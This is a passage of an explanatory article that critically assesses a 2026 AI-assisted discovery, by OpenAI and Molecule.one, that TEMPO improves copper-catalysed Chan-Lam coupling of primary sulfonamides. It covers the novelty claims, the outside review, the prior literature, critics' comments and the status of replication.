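TEMPO was the only one of the ten oxidants tested that clearly helped, which is more surprising than one oxidant outperforming the rest. Even a chemist who expected a mild oxidant to work had no obvious reason to choose TEMPO over benzoquinone, which lowered the yield.

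TEMPO was "uniquely effective" only within the first screen of ten oxidants, and four of those were always tested with added water, which may have made them less effective. In the second round, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO worked about as well as TEMPO, so at least two aminoxyls have the effect.

Rzymkowski and colleagues are also inconsistent about how unexpected the result was. They describe TEMPO as a surprise in their abstract, but as a "promising candidate" for keeping copper active without destroying the boronic acid in their introduction. They wrote the manuscript after they had the results, and introductions often make research look more direct than it was.

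### Less oxidation from an added oxidant

TEMPO reduced oxidative deboronation, which was surprising because chemists might expect an added oxidant to make an oxidation worse, as the strong oxidants often did.

Rzymkowski's group do not call TEMPO's effect surprising. They say the data suggest a "previously unreported role" for TEMPO in one part of the preprint and a "previously underexplored role" for aminoxyls in another. The second wording is safer, because they measured a drop in phenol but did not show how TEMPO caused it.

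The drop in phenol is the least surprising part of the result, since Vantourout's group had traced the phenol mainly to Cu(I) that had not yet been reoxidized.

### What outside chemists said

Four external experts reviewed the preprint before the announcement. OpenAI writes that their assessments supported its view that the result was novel and worth sharing. Byrski told Buntz that the four confirmed that the work "meets the novelty criteria for publication", and Jastrzębski writes that they judged it both impactful and novel. The companies have not published the reviews, so outsiders cannot tell which description is most accurate or whether the experts had reservations.

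The companies shared the results with independent experts on 4 June, 13 days before the announcement. That left little time for laboratory work, and neither company says that a reviewer repeated a reaction. This review was less demanding than peer review at a journal, where an editor chooses the reviewers and can reject the paper.

The preprint thanks Timothy Cernak, Mikołaj Chromiński, Abigail Doyle and Patrick Lam for comments and feedback. They may be the four reviewers, but neither company says so. Lam and Doyle were especially well placed to judge the novelty claim, because Lam's group had used TEMPO in this coupling and Doyle's had published the largest earlier screen of primary sulfonamides. Their feedback makes it less likely that the preprint missed a direct precedent from either group, but it does not mean that they endorsed the conclusions.

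Cernak, an associate professor of medicinal chemistry at the University of Michigan, is the only one of the four quoted in OpenAI's announcement. He called the reaction "a powerful demonstration" of combining high-throughput experimentation with AI, and praised its "exceptionally mild conditions", "practical oxidant" and "nicely general substrate scope".

The conditions are mild compared with many palladium couplings, but the reaction runs at 60 °C for 18 hours, whereas a classic Chan-Lam reaction runs at room temperature. "Nicely general" is also generous, since most pairs still gave 30% or less with TEMPO, and Rzymkowski's group itself describes the results as "strongly substrate-dependent". Cernak also called it a "new reaction", whereas OpenAI describes the work as an improvement to a known one.

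Independent criticism is scarce. Buntz's article quotes only people from the two companies. No known commentary has come from *Chemistry World*, *Chemical & Engineering News* or Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist whose blog often covers claims about AI in drug discovery.

The only critical discussion found so far is a Hacker News thread, *Using AI to improve a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (ilreb, 2026). An anonymous commenter who claimed to be a former chemist wrote "what's old is new again!" and compared the project to robotic screening around 1990, when a trained chemist chose which variables to change. The commenter thought this choice required only an understanding of what might affect the yield. Another commenter could not see what the project had gained over ordinary high-throughput work guided by machine learning.

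These comments carry little weight because they are anonymous, and they concern the use of AI more than the chemistry. The first is still reasonable, since an oxidant is an obvious thing to vary in an oxidative coupling. But choosing the right variable was evidently harder than it looks in hindsight, because Gandhi and colleagues, who are specialists, used no oxidant other than air in their 2025 screen.

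### Was it already known?

The best argument against the novelty claim is that both parts of the idea were already known. Chan and colleagues reported coupling sulfonamides in 1998. In 2001, Lam's group reported a "general" catalytic system of copper(II) acetate and TEMPO in air (Vincent, Clark and colleagues, *Copper-catalyzed general CN and CO bond cross-coupling with arylboronic acid*). A chemist who had read both papers could have tried TEMPO with a sulfonamide.

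Rzymkowski's group acknowledge Lam's work and claim only that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested TEMPO broadly in Chan-Lam coupling, developed a TEMPO method specifically for sulfonamides, or shown that TEMPO gives higher yields of N-aryl sulfonamides than air alone.

Byrski bases the claim on the preprint, the outside reviews and a "thorough search" with tools such as CAS SciFinder, a database of published reactions, papers and patents. Such searches are a standard way to look for earlier work, but the preprint does not list the search terms. Rzymkowski's count of later TEMPO studies leaves out papers that used TEMPO only to test for radicals. One of those papers could contain a coupling that TEMPO happened to improve. A database search might miss that result, and it would not find unpublished experiments at drug companies.

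| Part of the result | Known before June 2026 | What the new work added |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPO in Chan-Lam coupling | Lam's group used it by 2001 | tests on 96 substrate pairs in each round |
| Sulfonamides in Chan-Lam coupling | Chan's group coupled them in 1998 | more combinations of sulfonamides and boronic acids |
| TEMPO with primary sulfonamides | no reported benefit known | higher average yields than with air alone |
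| TEMPO and oxidative deboronation | no reported reduction known | less phenol on average |
| 4-Hydroxy-TEMPO | used in 2025 to couple 2-aminopyridines and form a ring | similar yields to TEMPO with primary sulfonamides |
| Scale of screening | 3,904 reactions by Gandhi's group | 10,080 reactions |

"Broadly tested" here refers to many combinations within one kind of nucleophile, which is how Maria tested TEMPO. Lam's group tried it on several kinds, with few examples of each. The two screens together used 14 primary sulfonamides and 9 boronic acids, but no ordinary amines, amides or phenols. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether TEMPO would help Chan-Lam coupling in general.

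The work is a modest but real advance in which a known additive improves a known reaction for a difficult class of compounds. The benefit was not obvious from the earlier papers, because Lam's comparison gave little reason to expect TEMPO to work better than air. No chemist working on sulfonamides had reported it in the 25 years since. But the work introduced no new reagent or type of bond, and its most original chemical suggestion, that TEMPO protects the boronic acid, is still a hypothesis.

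Molecule.one also calls the project "a first for organic chemistry", referring to the use of AI on an open-ended problem. An AI system could reach a modest chemical result in a new way, so this claim and the claim that the additive was surprising need separate evidence.

### Testing a doubtful idea

Jastrzębski calls the discovery "engineered serendipity". Chemists who can run only a few experiments usually choose the ideas most likely to work. Maria's rounds were large enough to include unlikely ideas too. In the first round, 6 of the 53 sets of conditions, or 576 reactions, included TEMPO. If TEMPO had failed, the other 47 sets would still have been useful.

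This is a good explanation of why TEMPO was tested, but it didn't take thousands of reactions to see the benefit. In the hand-run tests with equal amounts of copper, eight of ten boronic acids gave more product with TEMPO. A chemist who ran one of those reactions with and without TEMPO would probably have noticed an improvement. The thousands of reactions were more useful for showing that the effect extended across many substrates and that other oxidants did not produce it.

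Another commenter in ilreb's thread pointed out that the achievement is hard to judge without knowing how its cost compares with that of the alternatives. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Jastrzębski's essay gives a cost per reaction. Jastrzębski's argument depends on experiments being cheap, so a laboratory that pays more per well may still do better to test fewer, more promising ideas.

### Publication and replication by December 2026

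No journal version of the preprint is known under its original title as of early December 2026. In September, Molecule.one's website still linked to the copy hosted by OpenAI. The lack of a known journal version doesn't indicate that reviewers rejected the paper, because a six-month wait is not unusual in chemistry and a journal version could have a different title.

No independent replication is known either, although the procedures are public. OpenAI said the "stronger test" would be whether others could replicate the result and whether chemists found the method useful on a broader range of molecules. The hand-run reactions do not meet that test because Molecule.one's own chemists ran them.

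Little follow-up has been published either. OpenAI said in June that Maria's experiments had confirmed two of the other three proposals selected for the laboratory, OAI-M1-02 and OAI-M1-04, and disproved the third, OAI-M1-01. It was still analysing those results and did not describe the chemistry. The process in *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* is a separate discovery from the TEMPO work.
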